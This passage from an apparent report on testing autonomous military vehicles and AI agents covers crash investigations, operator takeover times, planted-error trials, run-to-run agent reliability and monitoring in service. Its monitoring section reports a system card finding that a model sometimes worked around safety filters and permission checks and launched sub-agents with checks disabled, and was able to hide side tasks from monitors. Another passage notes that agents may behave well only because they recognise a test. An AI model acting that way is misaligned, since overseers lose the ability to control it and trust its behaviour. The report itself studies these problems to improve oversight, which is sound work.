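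The tests showed that learned software could control a fighter in close combat manoeuvres with people on board, but there were far too few of them to show that dangerous errors were rare. Even 21 flights without such an error would put the upper bound on the rate at about 13 per cent per flight, and the software kept changing between flights. The safety pilots also offered less protection than it may seem. If the figure of 1,200 miles an hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet between them in about 1.1 seconds, so a pilot would have had to intervene well before they were that close.

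### Accidents in recent trials

The US Air Force has since begun testing uncrewed jets that will accompany its fighters, in a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. One of them, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025 and crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force, and announced on 21 May that flights had resumed.

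In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president traced the crash to an autopilot newly designed for the prototype. The fault did not involve tactics or recognising an enemy. General Atomics had tested its software architecture on several other aircraft, but trials on a surrogate with a different weight and balance could easily miss an error in the prototype's weight. The crash also suggests a risk in run-time assurance. Engineers usually trust the basic flight controls and use the monitor to check the more advanced software, but a fallback that relied on the same wrong weight might have failed in the same way.

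Breaking Defense reported that Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich saw the response to the crash as support for accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. That is reasonable when an aircraft with no one aboard crashes in a desert, because the programme loses a machine but learns about a fault before anyone depends on it. The same argument would not justify a similar risk over a town.

By December, the tests included weapons. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported that the aircraft had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Because the target was digital, the testers could examine the release of a real missile without endangering another aircraft, but they had to test the detection of a real opponent separately.

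Trials of uncrewed boats have had more trouble. In 2023, safety crews aboard the US Navy's Overlord test ships disabled the ships 13 times during trials in the Pacific, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*. This number would be easier to interpret with the hours the ships spent under autonomous control. Each intervention still deserves investigation, since it may have prevented an accident.

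Smaller boats had no such crews, and stopping is not always safe for a boat near other boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled unexpectedly during a naval test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat struck it, passed over its deck and landed back in the water.

A few weeks before that collision, a drone boat had capsized the support boat towing it and thrown the captain into the water. Reuters cited an unnamed source who blamed the two accidents on a combination of software failures and human error. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, which reproduces an unidentified earlier text, describes the capsizing in more detail. According to that text, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that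 kept the drone boat out of autonomous mode. The captain had no way to take control of the drone boat, and it remained unclear why it then turned and sped towards him.

If that account is right, the accident began with a working radio that delivered a valid command at the wrong time. An analysis of component failures could overlook this, whereas STPA would lead analysts to ask what happens if somebody enables autonomous mode during a tow, and who can stop the boat. The remedy might be a physical switch that only the towing crew can release. The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). A year later, the Navy was using this type of boat in an exercise with live weapons, as Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*.

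### Recording decisions without acting on them

Some systems are too dangerous to test fully in live trials and too hard to simulate convincingly. For these, Porter and colleagues propose a strategy modelled on how doctors are trained. A hospital lets a new doctor do the least risky procedures under supervision, and allows more as she proves competent. Similarly, an army could put a system into service but let it act only on its safest function. The system would run its riskier functions in the background and record what they would have done, while a person or a simpler program made the actual decisions.

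At first, the supply vehicle might only follow a human-driven lorry along a main road, with a safety driver on board. When the convoy reaches a village, the safety driver takes over, and the software records when it would have braked, steered or sounded the horn. If the software's choice differs from the driver's in 150 of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the testers can examine those 150 first. Some will be mistakes by the software and others by the driver, and in many either action would have been safe. As the evidence improves, the army can let the software drive through the easiest villages and gradually reduce supervision.

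Running the software alongside a human driver who keeps control lets testers see its decisions in realistic situations that they could never stage on a test range, at little extra risk. But agreement between the driver and the software is weak evidence when both have overlooked the same person. The recordings also stop being informative soon after the two disagree. If the driver stopped where the software would have kept going, testers can't observe how a pedestrian would have reacted or whether the software would have braked a second later. Each function therefore still needs a first trial in which it has real control, with a monitor and a fallback ready and nobody close enough to be hurt if both fail.

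## How are the people who work with the system tested?

Many autonomous systems still depend on a person after the trials end. A remote operator guides the supply vehicle past roadworks, a driver watches over a partly automated car, and an officer approves or rejects what a software agent recommends. If the vehicle makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 encounters and its operator corrects half of those mistakes, the two together fail once in 2,000. Testers can measure the first rate by testing the vehicle alone, but they have to test the human-machine team to measure the second.

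### Dividing the work during design

An army has to work out an autonomous vehicle's tactics before the design is finished. The concept of operations must specify who watches for which hazards, when the software hands over control, and what the vehicle does while it waits for an answer, and engineers build those choices into the software, the screens and the radio link. If a late trial shows that the operator needs to brake the vehicle herself, but the radio link takes two seconds to deliver a command, training her will not fix the problem.

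Sparrow and colleagues found no theory that designers can use to predict which division of work will succeed. They therefore want experiments with the real operators, or people very like them, during development. The Department of Defense similarly lists an unclear early concept of operations among the things that make teaming problems worse.

Sparrow and colleagues discuss two crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a stationary fire engine at more than 50 miles an hour. The car's radar probably produced so many false alarms for stationary objects that the designers had the software ignore those objects and left them to the driver. Both drivers were distracted. The software may have worked as its designers intended, but they divided the work between software and driver poorly, because people are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do.

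Some failures come from the interaction between the operator and the system. A vehicle might start to steer around a fallen tree just as the operator, who has seen the same tree, orders it to reverse, though either maneuver would have worked on its own. Even when only the operator or the system is at fault, it can be hard to tell which. If an operator keeps missing one type of threat, the sensor may not detect it, the software may misclassify it or rate it too minor for an alert, the screen may present the alert badly, or she may overlook a clear alert. Testers therefore need records of what the operator saw and did as well as records from the software.

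### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs an accurate picture of the system, including what it cannot do. She also needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, she may know a vehicle handles puddles badly but not realise it is approaching one.

The operator must also have the authority and the means to intervene. If she has to ask a commander before stopping a convoy, she may lose the seconds in which stopping would help. The same may happen if the vehicle can overrule her.

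The number of things an operator has to watch limits all of this. Suppose she supervises five vehicles and looks at each one's camera picture for three seconds in turn. Each vehicle then goes unwatched for 12 seconds at a time, during which it covers 180 metres at 15 metres per second. If each vehicle also needs help every 20 minutes, and helping takes two minutes, then five vehicles take up half her time and ten would take up all of it.

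Testers should examine different things depending on the operator's role. If the vehicle only recommends actions and she decides, the Department of Defense advises testers to focus on whether the screen lets her make an informed decision. If the vehicle acts and she can step in, they should test whether it detects its own problems and alerts her, and whether she responds well. A vehicle that works without her still has to carry out her instructions, so Porter and colleagues would measure how easily she can give an order, how often the vehicle starts a different task from the one she meant, and whether she can tell which task it is doing.

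Programmes sometimes add a human supervisor late, to make up for a weakness testers found in the machine. Porter and colleagues recommend extreme scepticism about such proposals until a trial shows that the supervisor can do the job.

### Better in routine, worse in failure

Automation that helps people while it works may leave them less able to cope when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that reached this conclusion. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the "lumberjack effect" is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

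It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, averaging −0.29.

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were 0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. An operator who receives a list of hazards and chooses the route herself may therefore recover from a fault better than one who watches the vehicle choose.

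These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment without accounting for how far apart they were. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and found no such trade-off.

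Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close, while the automated support kept working. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did suggest a trade-off. These are good reasons to doubt the negative result, but they do not show that the trade-off exists among experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. An army can investigate it by switching off the automation without warning in a simulator and comparing how well its own operators recover under two or three divisions of work.

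### How quickly can a person take over?

Researchers have studied recovery most closely in cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In the largest collection of results it cites, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle travels 41 metres in 2.72 seconds and 297 metres in 19.79 seconds.

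Designers cannot safely use the average to set the warning time, because a few people take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers take two seconds and the tenth takes 12, the mean is three seconds, but even a five-second warning would be too short for the tenth. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the warning exceeds what the driver needs, but get worse when it becomes too long, partly because drivers may mistake an early warning for a false alarm.

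Results from simulators may not carry over to the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. The people in those cars may have been watching the road more closely than volunteers told to read or watch a video in experiments.

The type of request also matters. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, links takeover alerts to takeover times about 65 per cent shorter. But the system can send an alert only if it detects that it needs help. If the software has missed a pedestrian, the supervisor gets no alert and has to notice the mistake herself.

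Recordings from ordinary traffic include takeovers that the driver started. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that control their own speed and steering under supervision. From these they selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6 per cent of the selected takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system switched off.

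Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one in front. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of cases, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A test that stops timing when the driver first touches the pedal would therefore record a successful takeover before the most dangerous moment.

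The gap was already closing, so this does not mean that the drivers made matters worse. The data also cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have, because every recording contains a takeover. To count those failures, testers need to know about every mistake the system made, including the ones nobody noticed.

### Is the team better than either partner alone?

Testers can compare a human-machine team with the person alone and the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments that had measured all three. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. On average, the team did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent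 confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended on which partner was better. The team beat both partners by an average of 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment used the same system design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

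A short calculation shows why supervising a very reliable machine is difficult. Let p be the share of decisions that the machine gets right, a the share of its right decisions that the supervisor accepts, and b the share of its wrong decisions that she accepts. Suppose that overruling a right decision always produces a wrong one, and that overruling a wrong decision always corrects it. The team is then right in a share

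pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

of cases. This exceeds p only if

(1 − p)(1 − b) > p(1 − a)

With p = 0.999, the left side is at most 0.001. If the supervisor wrongly overrules the machine more than about once in 1,000 decisions, she lowers the team's accuracy even if she catches every error.

A supervisor may be worth having even if she does not improve accuracy, because accuracy counts a needless stop and a missed pedestrian as equal mistakes. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023 and often involved students or people hired online, so their averages are weak evidence of how a trained operator would perform with a current system. Even so, an army that adds a supervisor cannot assume that the team will outperform the machine alone. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish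 from zero.

### Workload, awareness and trust

Testers often measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and three other aspects of a task. They can also give the operator a second task, such as answering radio calls, and see how much attention she has left for it. Very high workload harms performance because the operator drops some of her monitoring, and very low workload harms it because she gets bored and stops paying attention.

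Automation does not always reduce workload, since an operator may spend the time she saves managing the machine. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the same work with and without the system, including in busy periods. Even if the operator feels no less busy, the system may still help by keeping the vehicle on the road while she deals with an emergency elsewhere.

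The usual direct test of situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions such as where the second vehicle is, why it has slowed down and what it will do at the bridge. The questions must be about the current situation. Wickens and colleagues criticise the control-room study for asking which measurements were important, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

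To measure trust, the Institute for Defense Analyses developed a short questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020. People rate nine statements on a seven-point scale. The statements cover how well they understand the system and its limitations, whether it performs consistently, and whether they feel comfortable relying on it. The answers can show, for example, that operators like a system whose limits they do not understand.

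The aim is for users to have calibrated trust rather than high trust, meaning that they rely on the system where it is reliable and not elsewhere. Porter and colleagues want testers to ask about trust separately for each task and set of conditions, because most people would answer "it depends" to a general question. An operator might rightly trust the vehicle on a dry main road but not in a crowded market.

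People's reports may also reflect their own traits more than the system's. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers' stable traits mainly explained whether they felt they had enough time to take over. Testers therefore need to observe people's reliance on the system as well as ask about it. They often can't do this in an ordinary trial, because the instructions require everyone to use the system. Porter and colleagues suggest making its use optional in some trials. They argue that trust matters even when soldiers have orders to use their equipment, because soldiers often leave it behind or turn it off anyway.

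### Accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones

Even observed reliance can mislead testers who count only how often people accept the machine's recommendations. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations from a software agent, 900 of them right and 100 wrong.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 810 of 900 (90 per cent) | 90 of 100 (90 per cent) | 900 |
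| Second officer | 855 of 900 (95 per cent) | 45 of 100 (45 per cent) | 900 |

Both officers accept 900 recommendations, and both might rate their trust in the agent at six out of seven. But the first officer accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, so her review does not distinguish between them. The second officer rejects 55 of the wrong ones. To tell the officers apart, testers have to compare how often each accepts right recommendations with how often each accepts wrong ones, which requires an oracle that establishes which recommendations were right.

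Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell right from wrong from her general willingness to object. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects, and F the share of right ones that she rejects. A common measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the second officer, H is 0.55 and F is 0.05, so d′ is 0.13 + 1.64, or about 1.77. For the first officer, both shares are 0.10 and d′ is zero. If the second officer became more suspicious without becoming more able, she might reject 20 per cent of the right recommendations and 82 per cent of the wrong ones, and her d′ would still be 1.77.

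### Planting errors

A good system makes too few mistakes for a trial to show whether its supervisor would catch them. If the system errs once in 1,000 decisions on average, a trial of 500 decisions has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no errors. In an error-free trial, a supervisor who approved every decision without looking would have a perfect record.

A supervisor would have to review about 20,000 decisions to encounter 20 natural errors, which would take about 333 hours at one decision a minute. Testers can instead plant errors by replacing some of the system's right recommendations with wrong ones. If they plant 20 and the supervisor catches 16, her estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 56 to 94 per cent.

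However, planting 20 errors in 500 decisions makes errors about 40 times as common as they will be in use, and people look harder for things they expect to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

The measure of ability above shows how much this could matter for the second officer. In her trial, one recommendation in ten was wrong, but in service perhaps only one in 1,000 will be. She may then become less willing to object and reject only 0.5 per cent of the right recommendations. If her d′ stays at 1.77, she will catch only 21 per cent of the errors, compared with 55 per cent in the trial. The agent and the officer together would then let through one error in about 1,270 decisions, rather than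 the one in 2,200 that the trial suggested. Boredom could also reduce her d′ and make the true figure worse.

Takeover experiments have a similar weakness. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant in a driving simulator received nine takeover requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. This is a sensible way to compare warnings, but a driver on a real motorway may wait hours or months for a request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

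Testers can reduce this problem by spreading the errors across more people. If 40 supervisors each review 500 decisions with one planted error, the testers get 40 observations, and no supervisor has already seen a planted error in the test. If 32 of them catch it, the estimate is again 80 per cent, with an interval from 64 to 91. This estimates the average for the group but gives very little information about any one person. When testers do plant several errors per person, they should report the result for the first one separately, because supervisors are least likely to expect it.

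Porter and colleagues recommend that supervisors also use the system routinely for a long period before the trial, because complacency takes time to develop and a short test with new operators is unlikely to reveal it.

The planted errors have to resemble the system's own. A supervisor will easily notice a vehicle position in the middle of a lake, but may miss one that is 40 metres off, on the wrong side of a river. Mistakes made by earlier versions of the software are a good source. Because a missed error could hurt someone, testers should plant dangerous ones only in a simulator, or where a second person or device will stop the action. Airports continue such tests in service, using software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener about each one afterwards. This measures screeners' performance during ordinary shifts and also keeps them expecting to find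 something. If an army used planted errors to measure its supervisors and then stopped planting them, the supervisors' performance might therefore fall.

### Does transparency help the supervisor?

Supervisors might catch more errors if the system showed them what it was doing and why. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Chen and Barnes that tested this. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated landscape while doing other tasks, and a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One version only announced the change. A second also gave the reason, such as dense fog. A third added how long ago the information had arrived.

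The second version worked best. Without a reason, participants could not judge the suggestion well. With the extra detail, they were overloaded with information and became complacent, relying too much on the agent. The extra detail was relevant, since the age of a fog report affects whether a convoy should avoid the fog, but even useful information can make supervision worse when people have no time to use it.

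Other experiments also suggest that more explanation is not always better. Across the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected the human-AI team's performance. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes than people who saw only its answers, apparently because of information overload. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

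Testers can detect that last effect by comparing acceptance rates with and without the explanation. Suppose the explanation raises acceptance of right recommendations from 80 to 90 per cent, and of wrong ones from 40 to 60 per cent. Users would probably report more trust, and they would use the system more. But the gap between the two rates would shrink from 40 points to 30, and users would accept 1.5 times as many wrong recommendations. A warning that the camera can no longer detect the verge might widen the gap, because the operator would know when to doubt the vehicle.

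Software agents make this harder. Richard and colleagues expect operators to understand an agent less well because it is opaque and its behaviour changes, and to have more to supervise and less time to intervene when it delegates to other agents. They also point out that nobody can calibrate an operator's reliance on an agent without a stable record of how well it performs. Testers could freeze an agent's memory, plant one unauthorised step in a 40-step plan, and give some officers the full log and others a one-page summary. The full log shows the unauthorised step, but an officer with two minutes to read it has only three seconds for each step. The summary is quicker to read, but it may omit the unauthorised step if the agent writes it.

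## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

A sound test result can be a poor guide to how an autonomous system behaves in use. A software agent might write a 40-step plan in a test without a single unauthorised step, but an officer who relies on the agent a month later gets a new run, which may go differently. By then the agent may have been updated, stored new memories, joined a team of other agents or taken on a job that nobody planned for. It may also have behaved well in the test because it recognised that it was being tested.

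### Repeated runs

An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of its runs has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of completing eight independent runs without a failure. An office that used it once an hour would see at least one failure on most eight-hour working days.

Testers cannot judge how consistent an agent is from its average success rate alone. One agent might have a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it attempts any task. Another might always succeed at nine tasks out of ten and always fail at the tenth. Both succeed in 90 per cent of runs, but the first has a 43 per cent chance of getting any given task right eight times in a row, while the second does so for 90 per cent of tasks. Users can also learn not to give the second agent the tasks it fails.

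Testers therefore use two further measures. For a task with success probability p and k independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Testers run an agent several times on each task and calculate two measures, averaging each over all the tasks. One is the chance that at least one run succeeds, which matters when somebody can check several attempts and keep the best. The other is the chance that every run succeeds, which matters when nobody checks what the agent does.

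Recent studies have found a large gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. *AgentLens* (2026) tested a coding agent, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) used multi-stage analytical tasks, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) used planning problems from operations research. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks from an existing benchmark to see whether the recorded scores would hold.

| Test | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
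|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens* | 5 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| *DMAIC-Bench*, one agent on one group of tasks | 3 | 26 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 24 of 87 | 12 of 87 |
| *ORAgentBench*, easy tasks | 3 | 18 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| *ORAgentBench*, hard tasks | 3 | 11 of 34 | 1 of 34 |

The coding agent's overall score hardly changed across the five runs, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Half of the individual results changed from run to run, but these changes cancelled out in the average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found a similar pattern, in which recorded successes tended to get worse on repetition and recorded failures tended to improve. An army that tested an agent once on each task and then used it only for the tasks it passed would therefore overestimate how well it will do those tasks.

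Testers can't remove this variation just by turning off the deliberate randomness. Setting a language model's "temperature" to zero should make it always choose the most probable next word. In *WatchPoint* (2026), however, two runs of the same web-development agent at temperature zero gave different pass-or-fail results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute such differences to tiny rounding errors that depend, for instance, on how many other requests the server is handling. One changed word early in a task can lead to a different plan. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also examines whether ambiguous instructions cause variation. Testers could reduce that ambiguity by writing clearer instructions.

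Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to do a task. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one control program for each. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make an agent look inconsistent or overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of the benchmarks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

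Repeating trials is the obvious remedy, but a small number of runs gives a very rough estimate. If testers run a task ten times to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row, the standard unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of eight from those ten runs that contain no failure. The estimate is 100 per cent with ten successes, 20 per cent with nine, and about 2 per cent with eight. For an agent whose true success rate is 90 per cent, these estimates average out at the correct 43 per cent, but no single set of ten runs can give a figure close to that. Even after eight runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 31 per cent.

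Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing more tasks. An army that tested a system with a thousand runs of five tasks would learn a great deal about how it performs on those tasks, but little about how it performs on others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats attempts, tasks and scenarios as separate sources of uncertainty.

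### Judging the actions as well as the outcome

Suppose an agent has to book a lorry for a delivery, and testers run it three times. In the first run, it gets approval and then books. In the second, it books and then asks for approval. In the third, it cancels another unit's booking to free a lorry. All three runs end with the right lorry booked for the right day, so a test that checks only the outcome would pass them all.

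Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Changing the order is harmless when an agent reads two files, but not when one action is supposed to authorise the next. They also checked complete logs from simulated customer service for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or failing to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

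The same concern applies to medical agents. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) criticises reliability research for comparing final results instead of actions. It describes an earlier study that ran each clinical task three times but never compared the values the agent wrote into the records.

An agent may have many acceptable ways to do a job, so comparing each log with one model answer isn't enough. Testers can instead write rules that every acceptable sequence of actions must satisfy, such as "approval comes before any booking" and "the agent never cancels another unit's booking". A program can then check thousands of logs against these rules, however the agent words its messages. Because an agent's behaviour varies, Richard and colleagues also describe contracts that require the agent to obey a rule with at least a stated probability.

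Rules of this kind do not show whether a plan was wise. If testers ran 200 tasks five times each, with 40 steps per run, a person would need 111 hours to read all 40,000 steps at ten seconds a step. Testers often use another language model as the judge instead. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such judges change their verdicts when testers reword the scoring instructions without changing the meaning. In another experiment, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent. Model judges are therefore better suited to choosing which logs a person should read than to certifying an agent.

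### Updates and learning in service

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a system is updated to see whether anything has become worse. With conventional software, testers can often concentrate on the parts that the update could affect. But retraining a neural network can alter all its weights, so an update meant to improve the detection of cyclists may also affect the detection of people in wheelchairs.

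Run-to-run variation makes regressions harder to find. If the 113 changed results in *WatchPoint* had come from an old version and a new one, and half of them had gone from pass to fail, testers would have investigated about 56 apparent faults that the update did not cause. They need several runs of each version so that they can count the tasks that went from reliably solved to unreliable, and those that went the other way. If 30 tasks got worse and ten got better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in 1,000 cases. If 30 got worse and 30 got better, the average score might not change, but the 30 losses could include every task involving a pedestrian at night.

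Some systems can also keep learning after they enter service, so a test result describes them only as they were at the time of the test. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. People might not notice the change until the vehicle avoids a dry field.

The performance of a system that keeps learning in use can gradually drift away from what users need. Learning can also erase earlier skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, because a network stores old and new skills in the same weights. A supply vehicle that spends a year in a desert adjusting its weights to drive better on sand may lose its ability to drive on ice. The department warns that the danger is greatest when everyday work does not include rare but important situations, because the system then gets no practice at handling them.

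Engineers can limit the problem by freezing the network in service, collecting its experience centrally, and releasing updates based on that experience only after they pass the old tests. Those tests have to include ice even if the vehicle has not encountered any for a year. This approach makes adaptation slower. The department points out that a system that never adapts responds predictably to an enemy, and that one that learns could have a significant advantage. It also says that learning in service is not yet widespread.

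### Memory under an unchanged version

The naval agent's memory can change its behaviour without a software update, so nothing triggers a regression test. Suppose the agent records one night that a trawler with its transmitter switched off is "probably fishing". On later watches it treats that guess as an observation and pays less attention to similar ships.

Testers can look for the effect by running the same situation with an empty memory, with the agent's real memory, and with the real memory minus the entry about the trawler. If removing that one entry restores the agent's attention to such ships, the entry is the cause. Richard and colleagues call this kind of experiment state fuzzing. It is easier when each entry is labelled with its source and time, but developers rarely record these.

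Another remedy is a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the memory it had when it passed its tests. Testers give the twin and the agent in service the same sample of live inputs and compare what they do. They first have to know how often two runs of the twin differ on the same input. Suppose two runs of the twin differ in 11 per cent of cases, and the agent in service differs from the twin in 13 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that two-point gap, testers would need about 4,100 cases for each comparison. Some difference is also desirable, because the agent in service has learned since it passed its tests.

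Deleting a bad entry once testers find it may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it in summaries, passed it to other agents or based decisions on it. Richard and colleagues want corrections to reach everything that depends on the entry, and warn that damage can accumulate before the corrections do.

### Monitoring in service

Since testers can't anticipate every change, they also need to measure behaviour in use. For the supply vehicle, they might record how hard it brakes, how often it calls an operator and how often its fallback takes over. For a software agent, they might count the tools it uses and its requests for extra permissions.

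Monitoring can reveal behaviour too rare to appear in most tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on its AI models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes monitoring of Mythos 5.1 during internal use. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The company found that the model did these things to finish the user's task, not for any goal of its own. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 completions would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case.

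Problems take much longer to detect in a small fleet. Suppose the fallback takes over once in 100 journeys, and a bad update doubles that rate. A fleet that makes 100 journeys a week would have about eight takeovers in the next four weeks instead of four. But even at the old rate, eight or more would occur by chance in about one four-week period in twenty, so a month of data would leave the testers unsure whether the rate had risen.

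Monitoring detects a fault only after the system has met the situation in real use, and only if the monitor recognises the fault. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

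### When the mission changes

Even if a system does not change, its tests can become inadequate when people use it for something else. When aircrews began to use the GBU-12 bomb against moving vehicles, the old trials against buildings still showed how well the bomb followed a laser spot. Those trials had not covered where to hold the laser while the target moved, but the crews made that decision themselves. A weapon that chose its own aiming point would have had to recognise the vehicle and predict its path, and trials against buildings would have provided almost no evidence that it could.

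The change may also remove something the system depends on. The Department of Defense describes a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite and was built for a minor conflict. An army might later need it in a major war, where the enemy blocks the satellite signals.

Testers can save time by deciding which old results still apply. If the army moves its supply vehicle from America to Britain, the stopping distances are still valid for the same load and road surface, but the choice of lane needs new tests. Pedestrian prediction may need them too, though less obviously. The software may have learned from American recordings that people about to cross usually look left first, whereas in Britain they usually look right. Without a good model of how the software makes decisions, testers may not realise that the old result depended on which way people look.

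An urgent mission may leave little time to find out whether a system will behave in use as it did in tests. The department warns that commanders may send a system into conditions where it does not work, or that excessive retesting may keep it out of conditions where it does. An army could start with a safety driver aboard and a low speed limit while testers collect the missing evidence, if a slow, crewed vehicle is still useful for the mission.

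### Parts that fail together

Even when nothing changes over time, parts that work well alone may fail together. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody can find by examining the members separately.

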